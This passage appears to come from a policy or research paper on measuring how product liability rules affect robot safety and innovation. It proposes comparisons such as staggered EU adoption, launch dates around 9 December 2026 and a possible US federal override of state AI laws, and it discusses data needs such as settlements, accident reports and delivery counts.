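The new European product liability rules could provide better evidence of how liability affects safety and innovation, because they will not apply to every country and product at the same time. A federal override of state AI laws in the US could provide more. One precedent is *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), in which the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device under the FDA's strictest procedure blocks many state-law claims. Galasso and Luo found that litigation over such devices fell afterwards.

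| Change | Useful comparison | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| EU countries adopt the rules at different times | claims, settlements and insurance premiums in early and late countries | builders sell the same designs in both, and some delays may be short |
| Products launched before 9 December 2026 stay under the old rules | similar robots launched just before and just after the date | builders choose launch dates, and a later update may turn an old robot into a new product |
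| Finland excludes the defence for undiscoverable defects | product launches and claims in Finland and Germany | Finland already excluded it, so there is no change to study |
| Congress overrides state AI laws, if it passes such a bill | lawsuits in states that lose AI laws and in states that had none | the same bill might introduce new safety duties |

Researchers comparing countries that adopted the liability rules at different times should learn more about compensation than about design, because a builder is unlikely to make a safer robot for Lithuania than for Greece. It might, however, delay a launch or charge more in one of them. The comparison would require launch and major update dates, as well as data on prices, premiums, claims and settlements. Most settlements are confidential, so insurers or courts would have to share anonymous figures.

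To measure safety, researchers would also need accident reports and the number of deliveries or hours of use. If robots injure one pedestrian per five million deliveries, 50 million deliveries would lead to about ten injuries. A fall from ten to five could easily be chance, so they would also have to count emergency stops and collisions without injuries.

Publishing accident reports can lead to more lawsuits. From 1999 to 2019, the FDA kept some reports of medical device problems in a database it did not disclose to the public. Galasso and Luo (2024) found that the availability of public reports substantially affected the likelihood of litigation. If one European country published reports about robots and another kept them secret, a difference in the number of claims might come from the publication of reports rather than the liability rules. Researchers would therefore need to record when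 each report became public as well as when the accident happened.
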